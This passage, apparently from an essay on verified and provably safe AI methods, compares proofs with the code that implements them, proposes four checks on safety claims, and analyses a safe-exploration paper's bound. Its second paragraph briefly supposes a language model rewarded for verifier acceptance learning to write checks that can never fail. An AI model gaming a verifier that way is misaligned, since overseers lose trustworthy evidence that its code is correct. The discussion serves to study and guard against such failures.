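A proof of an algorithm still may not cover the code that implements it. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating several language model agents, has a machine-checked proof of its abstract algorithm. A full proof that its Rust code follows the algorithm is future work, partly because Verus, a verifier for Rust, does not yet fully support the style of code S-Bus uses. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes the same difficulty with Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. A formal specification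 prevents many design errors, but the code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever writes it, "whether humans or LLMs".

As proofs get easier to produce, the specification becomes the harder part to trust. A verifier accepts any program that meets its specification, even if the specification requires almost nothing. In Chapar, for example, a check in one client program repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. A language model rewarded for passing the verifier could learn to write such checks. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore evaluates AI-written Verus specifications on more than whether the verifier accepts them.

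The protection that Fonseca and colleagues describe is also weaker when one model writes both the code and the specification. The model is likely to repeat any misunderstanding of the task in both, whereas two people may misunderstand it in different ways.

One remedy is to break the program deliberately and check whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet by disabling random pieces of code. Finding a change that removed the exactly-once feature but still passed verification took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function. This search becomes more practical as automation becomes easier.

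Making proofs easier to produce would not help with many of the failures in reinforcement learning. CPO's bound would still be vacuous even if its proof were machine-checked, and a proof assistant cannot determine the norm of an unknown safety function or the prior of an unidentified theory.

### Checks a reader can demand

A reader can ask for four things before giving a safety method credit for its proof.

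- **A list of every substitution.** The list should show where the program departs from each condition of the theorem, including changes that appear only in the code. Conditions about the world belong on it too, with the evidence that they hold.
- **The theorem's own quantity, logged during training.** If the theorem limits the largest divergence at any state, a plot of the average is not enough. The log must also cover the right policies, which in language model training include the generator's.
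- **The numerical value of the bound.** This takes a few minutes with a calculator. The authors should print it beside the worst outcome that is possible anyway, so that readers can see whether the bound excludes anything.
- **An ablation toward the exact algorithm.** Unlike the PPO ablations, this test makes the program more faithful to the theory, with more samples, a more accurate solver or identical arithmetic. If the promised property improves, the theorem probably explains part of the method's success. If nothing changes, the explanation may lie elsewhere.

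The last test can take a lot of work, and it may be possible only on a tiny problem if it has to cover the worst case over all states. The first and third take almost none.

*SafeExplorer*, from July 2026, comes close to meeting this standard. It trains simulated robots to walk with help from a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. One theorem limits the difference between the return with this help and the return without it:

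$$|J-J^{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and β is the share of time the robot would spend outside the safe region without help. The experiments used r_max = 10 and γ = 0.99, which gives the constant of about 200,000 mentioned earlier.

The program can't measure β during training because the recovery controller keeps intervening. The researchers therefore ran the finished policies without the controller and measured β directly. They reported the bound alongside the measured return difference.

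| Robot | Measured β | Bound | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (simulated four-legged robot) | 0.00024 | 48 | 9.3 |
| Go1 (model of a commercial four-legged robot) | 0.032 | 6,400 | 585 |

The paper states that the bound is informative only when β is below 0.01, which excludes Go1, and it does not rely on the bound's numerical value even for Ant. It also says that the theorem does not limit falls, so its main safety result, 21 to 255 times fewer falls in training than with PPO, is purely experimental. With the falls from training the recovery controller included, the reduction is about 21-fold on one robot but only two- to threefold on the other two.

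*SafeExplorer* also acknowledges that its program differs from what its other theorem assumes. The theorem shows that a gradient estimate is unbiased, but the program keeps PPO's clipping and data reuse, and adds an imitation term that the theorem doesn't cover. In an ablation on a third robot, correcting the gradient without the other changes produced the lowest reward of any version, so the correction alone does not explain the method's results.

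The table still contains a mismatch of the kind Castro warns about. The theorem concerns discounted return, which cannot exceed 1,000 with these settings. The experiment's returns reached about 5,400, so they must be undiscounted, and the measured differences are not quite what the theorem bounds. Readers can discover this only because the paper reports the discount factor, the reward limit and the returns.
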